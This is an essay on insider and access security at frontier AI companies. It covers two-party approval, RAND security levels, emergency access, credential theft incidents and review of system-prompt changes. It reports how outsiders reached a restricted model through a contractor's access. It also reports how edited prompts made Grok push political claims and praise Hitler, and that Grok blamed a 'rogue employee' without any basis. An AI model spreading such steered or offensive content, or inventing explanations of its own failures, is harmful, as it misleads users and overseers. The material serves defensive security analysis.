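Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from 2023, called for "two-party control" of all systems used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical production systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time, and give a business reason. Anthropic pointed to similar rules in food, medicine and finance, argued that even young AI companies without large budgets could adopt the practice, and suggested that governments make it a condition of their contracts. The company said it was still putting the controls in place. Two years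 later, it listed two-party authorization among its protections for model weights, a narrower claim than the post's "all systems".

### What RAND's security levels require

RAND (2024) set out a more detailed standard with five security levels for model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, and matched each level to the attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) presents a second RAND framework, which adds measures to protect the techniques and know-how behind the models. The table shows the main measures at each level that concern insiders.

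| Level | Attackers it should stop | For model weights | Added for algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff | Confidentiality agreements that cover research methods |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Logs of sensitive interactions with the weights | Sharing only with teams that need the research; formal exit procedures |
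| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Multiparty authorisation; software that makes copying harder; an insider-threat programme | Time-limited privileged access; behavioural monitoring; spot checks |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Occasional integrity tests of staff; hardware limits on output | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; compulsory holidays and job rotation |
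| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone | Vetted staff; no remote work; nobody with access to more than one top compartment |

Level 2 for weights does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore reach level 2 and still give every engineer standing access. Level 3 is the first to address insiders directly, and its measures include most of the procedure in the example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe short-lived administrator credentials that require a specific justification, such as a fault report, and that the system removes automatically. They also recommend "privilege bracketing", under which staff do routine work from ordinary accounts and switch to a powerful one only for a defined task.

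Two-person control starts at level 3 for weights but only at level 4 for insights. The difference makes sense because a company can keep weights on a few servers that most staff never touch, whereas researchers read code and documents all day and could hardly get a colleague to approve each access. The compulsory holidays at level 4 can reveal problems that approval can't, because an administrator who is hiding something may have to tend to it every day, and whoever takes over may notice anomalies.

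The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Time limits on access don't resolve this. If 200 engineers are eligible to ask for access, a rival company has 200 people it could try to bribe, even if on average fewer than one has access at any moment. Cutting the list to 20 would reduce that risk, but the company might find that none of the 20 was awake at 2:10 in the morning.

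*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly level 3. That seems too high for protection against insiders. RAND defines level 3 as likely to stop them, yet Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 risk report that it had not made the investments needed to defend against sophisticated insiders. Under level 3, companies should also avoid interactions with a model that bypass monitoring or constraints, but Anthropic's contractors had used models with filters and logging switched off for eleven months. The essay also cites two protections in the February report that go beyond level 3. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which is a level 4 measure, and it caps outgoing bandwidth, though it does this through the network and level 4 requires it in hardware. A single level is therefore a poor guide to how a company would cope with a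 dishonest engineer.

Stricter levels also slow work down more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at level 3, and expect levels 4 and 5 to change how the whole organisation works. Their experts mostly agreed that strong measures are effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the expense.

### When nobody is awake to approve

If no colleague answers at 2:12, the engineer can use emergency access, which lets her skip normal approval in urgent cases. Engineers often call this "break-glass" access, after the panel over a fire alarm. She declares an emergency and gets in at once, which alerts the security team. The company records her access, and the next day somebody checks what she did and whether it was necessary.

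Without such a route, staff may make their own. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national auditor, examined four public health trusts and found that staff in two of them had borrowed each other's user names and passwords to open patient records. This is worse than an official exception because the log then shows the wrong person. At RAND's level 5, however, companies deliberately keep no alternative means of recovering a lost key, and they don't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. They accept a longer outage because an attacker could also use any emergency route.

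Hospitals have long experience with emergency access, since a doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient who was not assigned to them. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied the access logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used the exceptions too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptional. The log was so large, and so many of the reasons in it were stock phrases or uninformative, that nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. That figure is secondhand and may come from a different hospital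 than the one Røstad and Edsberg studied.

The hospital's controls failed because there were so many exceptions, though they may have looked sound on paper because every exception was recorded. A growing share of access through the emergency route is therefore a warning sign for an AI company. If 30 of the company's 1,500 grants a year are emergencies and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 15 hours a year. At 600 emergencies they take 300 hours, and the reviewers will probably start to skim. It seems reasonable to investigate when emergencies reach one in twenty grants, though the hospital study doesn't establish that threshold. The company should also look at who is using the route. Thirty emergencies during one bad week of outages are less worrying than thirty spread evenly over the year across every team, because the second pattern suggests a habit.

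When emergency access becomes more frequent, the usual remedy is to fix the normal access process rather than restrict emergency access. Røstad and Edsberg found that when staff gave informative reasons for exceptions, those reasons were a good starting point for working out how to meet the same needs through normal access. If one team uses emergency access every Monday to restart the same service, it probably lacks a permission it should have. An AI company can also be stricter than a hospital, because most chatbot faults can wait a few minutes for a second person. Yeng and colleagues note that blocking a legitimate request in health care can lead to a death.

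### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Companies often apply these controls less strictly to contractors and partners, whose own employers hire and supervise them. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had been using it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and its evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

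*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group reached the model by combining the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, with a guess about where the model was. The guess drew on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks.

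Anthropic said it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity had spread further. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. The incident is probably the two-week misuse by data-labelling contractors that Anthropic disclosed in August, since Bloomberg's story appeared exactly two weeks after the model was announced.

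Least privilege would probably have prevented this. The server should refuse any account that lacks permission to use a model, even if someone guesses the model's location. Anthropic seems to have relied, at least in this vendor's environment, on people not knowing where to look. A time limit would have helped less. If the contractor's access had expired every evening, their legitimate work would have justified renewing it each morning, and the group could have carried on.

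David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, where he thought thousands of people could probably use it. He also said China must already have had access, but his only evidence was the ease of this breach. His argument about the number of users is stronger. Anthropic can decide which companies get the model, but unless it issues a separate account to each person, it can't tell who is using the model or withdraw one person's access without cutting off the whole company.

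Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are a harder case because some of their tests need deeper access than a contractor's work does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence institute RUSI, drew on 39 experts. It lists seven security risks of such access, including stolen credentials and access that persists, and recommends least privilege and time limits. It also warns that developers who fear these risks restrict access so much that evaluators can't do their job. Developers can give evaluators deeper access without making it permanent by ending it with the evaluation. The developer should set the end date when it opens the account, because both organisations may forget to close it later.

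### The dispute over who counts as an insider

A company's promises about insiders depend on how it defines them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the company's safety commitments, promised strong protection of model weights against most attackers but excluded "sophisticated insiders". It defined these as insiders who have persistent access, or can request time-limited access, to systems that process model weights. All 200 engineers in the earlier example would meet this definition, even those who never made a request, so replacing standing access with access on request would not have extended the promise to cover any of them.

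Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to other firms, including Amazon and Google, whose staff and executives can get physically close to the machines. A critic then argued publicly that some of these people could steal the model weights, especially with help from senior management. If they did not count as insiders, Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from them, and the critic thought it was breaking that promise.

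A member of Anthropic's staff first replied that such people could meet the definition of sophisticated insiders, whom the promise did not cover. The critic objected that this would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers of the policy would have imagined 50 to 100. The policy also listed "internal employees" among possible attackers, and the people the critic had asked took "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee.

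The staff member then said they had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights. On the staff member's reading, the promise did, after all, cover a data-centre technician without authorisation. The staff member believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners' security.

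The argument then turned from wording to engineering. A defender of the company pointed to the Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can read customers' data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand them.

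The critic made the stronger argument about wording, since Anthropic's own employee could not explain the disputed phrase. The engineering question is harder to settle from outside. NCC Group's review is good evidence about what Amazon's administrators can do through the system, but weaker evidence about what someone who can open the machine could do, and it does not cover other providers. The critic also became less sure of the numbers, and ended by suggesting that hundreds of people, or only tens, might have both the opportunity and a motive.

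A company could avoid much of this confusion by replacing the word "insider" with separate counts of the people who can read the weights now, those who can request access, and those who have physical access to the machines, whoever employs them. Each group needs a different control. Time limits work for the first group and approval for the second, but a technician who can physically reach the machines does not have to file a request.

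## Keeping administrative work apart from email, browsing and personal accounts

Approval and time limits control what an account may do, but not which programs on the administrator's computer can act through it, so an attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can use whatever access the engineer is granted. The malware that let the attacker in could have arrived months earlier with a free game or an email attachment, when the engineer wasn't doing any administrative work.

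### How credentials escape

On an ordinary desktop computer, a program usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it. A game can therefore read most of that person's files, including those where the browser stores passwords, and may be able to record what they type. Browsers encrypt saved passwords but must decrypt them on the same machine, and criminals have written malware, which security companies call infostealers, that decrypts them too.

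Infostealers also take session tokens. After a person logs in, the website gives their browser a token, often stored in a cookie, so that they don't have to log in again for every page. A thief who copies the token can often continue the session on another computer without the password or the second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, that multifactor login requires.

Work credentials can also end up in personal accounts. If an engineer has signed in to the browser on a work laptop with a private Google account, saving a password can copy it to that account and to every other device signed in to it, such as a shared family computer. The company can't inspect those devices or erase the password from them. Using personal accounts on a work laptop also puts the employee's privacy at risk, since an intruder can get into any account left open there, and so can company investigators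 if they have to take the laptop away and examine it.

A company with many administrators should expect an infection sooner or later. If each of 200 administrators has a 1% chance a year of picking up an infostealer on the machine they use for administration, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If using a separate machine for administration cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the company's chance falls to about 18%. Cutting the number of administrators from 200 to 20 would have about the same effect.

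### Work passwords in personal accounts and on home computers

In 2023 an intruder obtained a work password from Okta, which manages logins for other companies, probably through an employee's personal account. The employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a company laptop, and the user name and password of a service account were saved in the employee's personal Google account. Service accounts are normally used by software rather than by a person, and this one had permission to view and update customers' support cases. The intruder used it between 28 September and 17 October to access files from 134 customers. Some of the files contained session tokens, which the intruder used to hijack the sessions of five customers.

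Okta established where the password had been saved but not how the thief got it. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, says the "most likely" route was a break-in to the employee's personal Google account or personal device. If that is right, blocking personal browser profiles on work laptops would have prevented the theft. Okta later blocked them, at almost no cost, with a setting in the business version of Chrome.

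The intruder also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used Okta's support system. Many were administrators at Okta's customers, so the list was useful for targeting further attacks. Bradbury reports in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the exceptions included customers in two high-security government environments, whose separate support system the intruder never entered.

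LastPass, a password manager company, allowed work passwords on home computers. In August 2022 an intruder got into a developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. The repositories contained an encrypted key to the backups of customers' data. Only four senior engineers had the key to decrypt it, and they kept that key in their work password vaults. LastPass said in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly that the intruder targeted one of the four because of the controls protecting LastPass's data centres.

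The engineer's home desktop computer had a version of Plex, a media streaming program, with a known flaw. The intruder used the flaw to install a keylogger, a program that records typing, and captured the engineer's master password. The intruder got past the multifactor login with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. Because LastPass let staff link their personal and work vaults, the master password opened both.

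LastPass replaced the access keys to its backups between 16 and 18 August, but this didn't end the theft because the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's work vault on 20 August. The theft continued until 22 September, and the intruder took personal data on 1,631,410 customers in Britain. The passwords in customers' own vaults were encrypted, and Britain's data protection regulator found no evidence that the intruder had decrypted them.

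The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 (*Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited*, 2025). It found that LastPass had broken the law both by letting senior staff open work vaults on personal devices and by letting them link their work and personal vaults. Restricting work vaults to company-managed computers with approved software would have been more useful than preventing the link, because the keylogger could still have captured the engineer's work password the next time the engineer typed it. LastPass already required a company laptop for remote access to its internal network, but not for access to the vaults that held the keys to its backups.

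The ICO accepted that a company computer would have reduced the risk but not removed it, because the first break-in was also on a company computer. LastPass banned linked vaults in May 2023 and finished issuing company mobile devices to all staff at the end of 2024, more than two years after the theft.

### Contractors' computers and connected apps

In 2024, thieves stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other businesses' data. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the thieves had logged in with passwords collected earlier by infostealers. According to TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had previously exposed credentials, some dating back to November 2020. The affected accounts had no multifactor login, so a stolen password could be enough to get in,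 even if it was more than three years old.

Some of the infections began on contractors' computers. CyberScoop quotes Mandiant as saying that in "several" of its investigations, the infected machines had also been used for games and pirated software. Computer Weekly says "many cases", which overstates Mandiant's wording. Doing clients' work on a machine that never ran such software would have stopped these infections from exposing clients, though multifactor login would probably have protected more customers. One contractor's infected computer can also expose several clients. Mandiant warned, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that contractors often use the same unmonitored device to access several organisations' systems.

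An infostealer can also harm a company without infecting any of its machines. Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and apps, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Vercel's statement that the attack began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. From there, the intruder took over the employee's work Google account. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the attack to an infostealer at Context.ai in about February. It reports that the attackers used OAuth tokens, which let an outside app act in someone's account without their password.

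The intruder could read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include credentials. Vercel called the exposed variables non-sensitive, but it hides only the values that customers mark as sensitive, so an unmarked variable could still contain a working key. Keeping outside apps separate from work accounts would have stopped the intruder. A company can require its administrators to approve each app before it connects to any work account, and to refuse apps that ask for more access than they need.

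### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

The October 2026 entry into Anthropic's business systems also went through outside software, but neither company's account mentions personal use. Cathedral, a security start-up, was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post article based on Cathedral's draft report. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways in through flaws in third-party business software, and that these gave access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

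Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The several days and Cathedral's 12 hours could both be right if the 12 hours covers only the attack on the outside tools.

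A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more of Anthropic's side. The company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access that day. It disabled the business software until the vendor had confirmed a fix. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed only the minimum data, in line with good research practice.

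Both companies have an interest in how the story is told. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wants to protect its reputation for security. The Post invited Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, to read the draft. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he said the risk from connected apps was common.

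If Anthropic's account is accurate, the separation between its business software and its models worked. Separating the business tools from one another would have limited the damage further, because a sales tool does not need access to salary records or staff messages. The messages matter most to an AI company because, according to 凤凰网, some of those on Slack discussed advanced AI models.

### Keys that staff publish themselves

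Staff sometimes publish credentials by accident. A programmer may paste a key into a script to make it run and later upload the script to GitHub, where anyone can read it. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had published a key in this way. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a company that searches GitHub for exposed credentials, had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

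Krebs reported a second case in July 2025. Marko Elez, a founder of Cathedral who then worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, had published a key to more than 40 of xAI's models. Elez was not an xAI employee, so training xAI's staff would not have prevented this leak.

In November 2025, Wiz, a cloud security company, searched GitHub for leaked credentials belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. It checked the companies' current code, old versions, deleted copies and the logs of automated jobs, as well as public code belonging to individual employees and contributors. Wiz reported that 65% of the companies had leaked secrets that it could verify. Nearly half of its warnings failed to reach the company or received no reply.

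Wiz's 65% figure can't be an exact share of all 50 companies, because 65% of 50 is 32.5. It also counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as one whose leaked key opens private models. Wiz sells security products, so it benefits from a high figure. Even so, its method shows why a company needs to check more than its own code, since an employee's hobby repository may contain a work key. Deleting the file isn't enough, because older versions and other people's copies can survive. The company has to cancel the key before a thief or an AI agent finds and uses it.

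### Six remedies and what they cost

The table lists the remedies roughly in order of increasing cost and strength. The costs are based on 200 administrators, two $50 hardware keys for each administrator, and $1,500 per dedicated laptop.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it would probably have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate administrator accounts | A few days of setup | None of these incidents by itself |
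| No email or general browsing from those accounts | Some inconvenience | None of these incidents by itself |
| Scanning code for secrets | A subscription and staff to act on alerts | The xAI leaks, if the scan blocked the upload |
| Hardware keys | $20,000 | The Snowflake thefts |
| Short-lived credentials | Months of engineering | The Snowflake thefts and xAI leaks; perhaps Okta |
| A dedicated administration machine | $300,000, plus time lost switching | LastPass, probably Okta, and the Snowflake infections on contractors' machines |

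British and Australian government guidance nevertheless starts with the first two. Cyber Essentials, Britain's government-backed certification scheme, requires separate accounts for administration, with no email or web browsing on them. Australia's Essential Eight, in its November 2023 edition, includes similar rules at its lowest level. If an engineer who follows these rules opens a malicious attachment, it runs under an ordinary account, which can't change a server. The rules limit the damage from everyday mistakes, but if both accounts are used on the same machine, a keylogger can still record both passwords.

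A complete ban on web access would stop many administrators at an AI company from working, because they manage rented servers through web pages. The Essential Eight makes an exception for accounts that an organisation has explicitly authorised to use online services. The company can list the few addresses those accounts need and block the rest.

Secret scanning works best before code leaves the programmer's computer, when the software can still block the upload. It recognises credentials mainly by their format, so it can miss a plain password. Alerts about published keys should go to a team that can cancel the keys. At xAI, a warning about one key went only to an employee, and the key kept working for almost two months.

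A hardware key is a small device that proves its owner's identity when they log in. It responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. It does not protect the session after login, so someone who steals the session token, the data that keeps a user logged in, can still use the session. Okta therefore gave its customers' administrators sessions that end by default after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. It also introduced an option that makes administrators log in again if their session moves to a different network.

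Short-lived credentials extend time-limited access to the keys that people and programs use. A key that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it on GitHub the next day. The LastPass theft shows the limit of this approach, because an intruder who still has access to a company's credential store can take the new credentials too.

A dedicated machine is the strongest remedy because it never holds games, email attachments or personal browser profiles. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls it a privileged access workstation and published principles for designing one in 2025. The Essential Eight requires something similar at its highest level, though it also accepts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. From the second level up, the virtual machine must not run inside the administrator's ordinary working environment, where malware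 could monitor it.

An administrator who needs to read e-mail can open a window from the dedicated machine onto an ordinary computer elsewhere, so that a malicious attachment runs on the ordinary computer. Controlling the dedicated machine from an everyday laptop removes this protection, because malware on the laptop can record every keystroke. The NCSC calls this "browsing up" and warns against it. An organisation can still let staff pay a bill on a work laptop, provided that administrators use a different machine for operational systems.

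None of the six would reliably have stopped the attacks on Vercel or Anthropic, which came through connections between online services. A company also needs to approve those connections one by one and remove the ones nobody uses.

### Why staff get round the rules

Using separate machines for administrative and everyday work is inconvenient. An engineer who switches between them six times a day and loses two minutes each time wastes 12 minutes a day. For 200 engineers, that adds up to 40 hours a day, the working time of five people, and would soon cost more than the laptops. Engineers are most tempted to make an exception when they have an error message on one machine and need to search for it on the other. Some will email themselves the text, save a password in the everyday browser or log in to the server from the everyday laptop.

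Staff may also take the risks less seriously if they are told what to do but not why, according to NCSC guidance quoted by the ICO. The LastPass engineer's case is a useful example for training, since few people would guess that a media program at home could expose the data of more than a million customers. It is less useful as an example of staff breaking rules, because LastPass allowed staff to open work vaults at home and had promoted linked vaults to its business customers since 2019.

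A company can prevent most of this evasion by having its servers refuse administrator logins from any machine that isn't on an approved list. It then has to make the approved machine practical to use, with a safe way to move text between machines and a replacement available when one breaks. Engineers on call also need an approved machine at home. If the only one is at the office, an engineer woken by an alarm at night will have to choose between leaving the outage to continue and getting around the rule.

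## Changing a live model's instructions or a training run

An engineer with an uncompromised computer and properly granted access can still change what a chatbot tells its users. They might do this for a political cause or because they sincerely believe the change will help, so the company needs to check the change itself as well as control who can make it.

### How a few words reach every user

The system prompt is part of every conversation, so adding one sentence to it can change the answers millions of users get, even on subjects the person who added it never thought about.

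The New York Times tested how system prompts affected Grok, xAI's chatbot, by asking it 41 political questions under the different prompts xAI had used. Under the prompt of 16 May 2025, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. By 6 July, xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and it replied that data associated the left with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). People who edit a prompt therefore can't assume that it will have only the effects they intended. A version of Grok xAI sells to businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave more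 neutral answers.

Engineers can usually change a prompt without rebuilding any software, which makes it tempting to skip the checks that code goes through. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had this problem with its settings. It released new software to its own employees first and then to growing percentages of customers, but a changed setting reached its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two outages caused by bad settings, one of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025 and one of about 25 minutes on 5 December. Nobody has surveyed how AI companies review their prompts, but Anthropic did not announce tighter controls on prompt changes to its coding assistant, Claude Code, until April 2026, after a mistake.

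### A procedure for changing a prompt

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how staff tried to stop a new model, Opus 4.7, from writing too much. They added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. They tested the line for several weeks, saw no harm and released it on 16 April. Users complained that the product had got worse. Staff then ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

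In a sound procedure, an engineer who wants to change a live model's instructions first submits a written proposal with the exact wording, the models and products it will apply to, and the effect she expects. A second person compares the old and new text and approves or rejects the change. The servers must accept only approved text, because otherwise an engineer in a hurry can skip the review.

The company then asks the model a fixed set of questions under the old and new prompts and compares the answers. The set has to include subjects the change isn't supposed to affect, such as politics, programming and baseball. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It also removes lines one at a time to see what each one does, which is called ablation. Ablating a 200-line prompt with a 1,000-question test takes 200,000 answers, which would cost $2,000 at an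 assumed one cent per answer.

After the tests, the company releases the new prompt to a small share of users. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and the new prompt spoils one answer in 1,000. It would spoil about 417 answers in the first hour if released to everyone, but only about four if released to 1% of traffic.

A person, or more likely software, has to find those four among the roughly 4,200 answers given in that hour. A random sample of 500 answers would have only a 39% chance of including a spoiled one, compared with 95% for a sample of 3,000. If a prompt spoils one answer in ten, the fault will show up within minutes, but a short trial can miss a rarer fault. Anthropic has added waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

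If the answers get worse, the company restores the previous prompt. Because that prompt has already passed review, an engineer on call can safely restore it alone, and software can do so automatically when a metric crosses a set limit. The people responsible also need working access to the controls. During both Cloudflare outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed.

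Staged release is hardest to accept in an emergency. Cloudflare's December outage began with an urgent attempt to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw, and a slower release would have left them exposed for longer. Cloudflare still concluded that it rarely needs to change settings everywhere at once. In a 2026 follow-up post, it said it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. An AI company can shorten the stages for an urgent fix instead of skipping them, since even ten minutes at 1% of traffic would reveal a gross error.

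### Two unapproved edits at xAI

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt was changed to include an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. Users noticed the line because xAI let people see the prompt, and several posted about it on X.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to Babuschkin, an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. His claim that the system was "working as it should" is only half right, because openness helped users find the instruction,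 but nothing had stopped one employee from applying it to all of them.

The second, much more conspicuous edit came on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples of questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

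xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke company policy. The full statement, which VentureBeat reprints, adds that someone had circumvented an existing review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, explain how they got past the review or say what happened to them. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" in replies to users, but a chatbot has no independent knowledge of who edited its prompt, so this adds nothing to the company's account.

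xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The table tests each remedy against both edits.

| Remedy | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the prompts | Users found the line because they could read the prompt | Useful only if the public copy shows what is running |
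| Review that staff can't bypass | A second person would have seen the line before users did | Would have blocked the edit |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Could easily have missed it, since the answers looked ordinary | Would probably have caught it quickly |

Mandatory review is the strongest of the three measures, but only if software enforces it. A review process already existed in May and failed, so a second rule telling staff to use it would have achieved little. xAI's promise that employees "can't" change the prompt without review implies a technical block, but the company has not shown how the block works. Review is also weaker when the person who wants the change outranks the reviewer.

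Publishing prompts and monitoring answers work only after a change has gone live, and they suit different faults. A monitoring team would almost certainly notice a chatbot that answers a baseball question with South African politics. The team could have noticed the February edit from the answers alone only by asking about misinformation and recognising which sources were missing, whereas anyone who read the prompt could see the problem immediately.

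### When the company approves a harmful change

In July 2025 Grok failed far more seriously, and xAI did not blame an unauthorised employee. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how the company had updated Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Fortune (2025) reported that users were already complaining that Grok had shifted to the right after a prompt change. That day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

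xAI apologised and traced the failure to its own code. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed software that feeds into Grok, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The update brought in old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, xAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk offered a further explanation. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model.

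These explanations are compatible. xAI also blamed the failure on an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". If the old code added that instruction to the prompt, both the code and the prompt were at fault, and a reviewer who read only the prompt file would not have seen the line. Tests therefore need to capture the complete text that reaches the model, including anything the software adds.

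Approval by a second person would not have been enough in July, because a reviewer judges what a change is meant to do. Anthropic had a similar problem with code it released on 26 March 2026. The code was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once after a long pause, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The code had passed several human and automated reviews and a series of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When staff later gave Opus 4.7 the code and enough surrounding context, it found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better automated review may therefore catch more of these faults, but only a trial on real traffic would have shown how Grok reacted to a live feed of extremist posts.

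### Whether the published prompts are the ones in use

The July failure also let outsiders check xAI's promise to publish its prompts. The programmer Simon Willison searched the published history for the sentence about offending people and didn't find it. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, concluded that xAI's manual process for updating the public copy was inadequate and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. His failed search is good evidence that the public copy was incomplete, since xAI itself supplied the missing sentence. The gap also weakens the Times's test a little, because reporters recreating an old version of Grok need the prompt xAI actually ran.

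xAI did publish some later changes. In mid-July it altered Grok 4's prompt to stop the model from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison (2025) linked to the public record of that edit. But in September 2026 the GitHub page of xAI, which now uses the name SpaceXAI there, showed that nobody had updated the prompt collection since 18 November 2025. The company had updated several other projects on the same page within the previous month or two. It is possible that Grok's prompts stayed the same for ten months, but The Decoder lists four changes in the first half of July 2025 alone. The more likely explanation is that xAI stopped keeping the public copy up to date.

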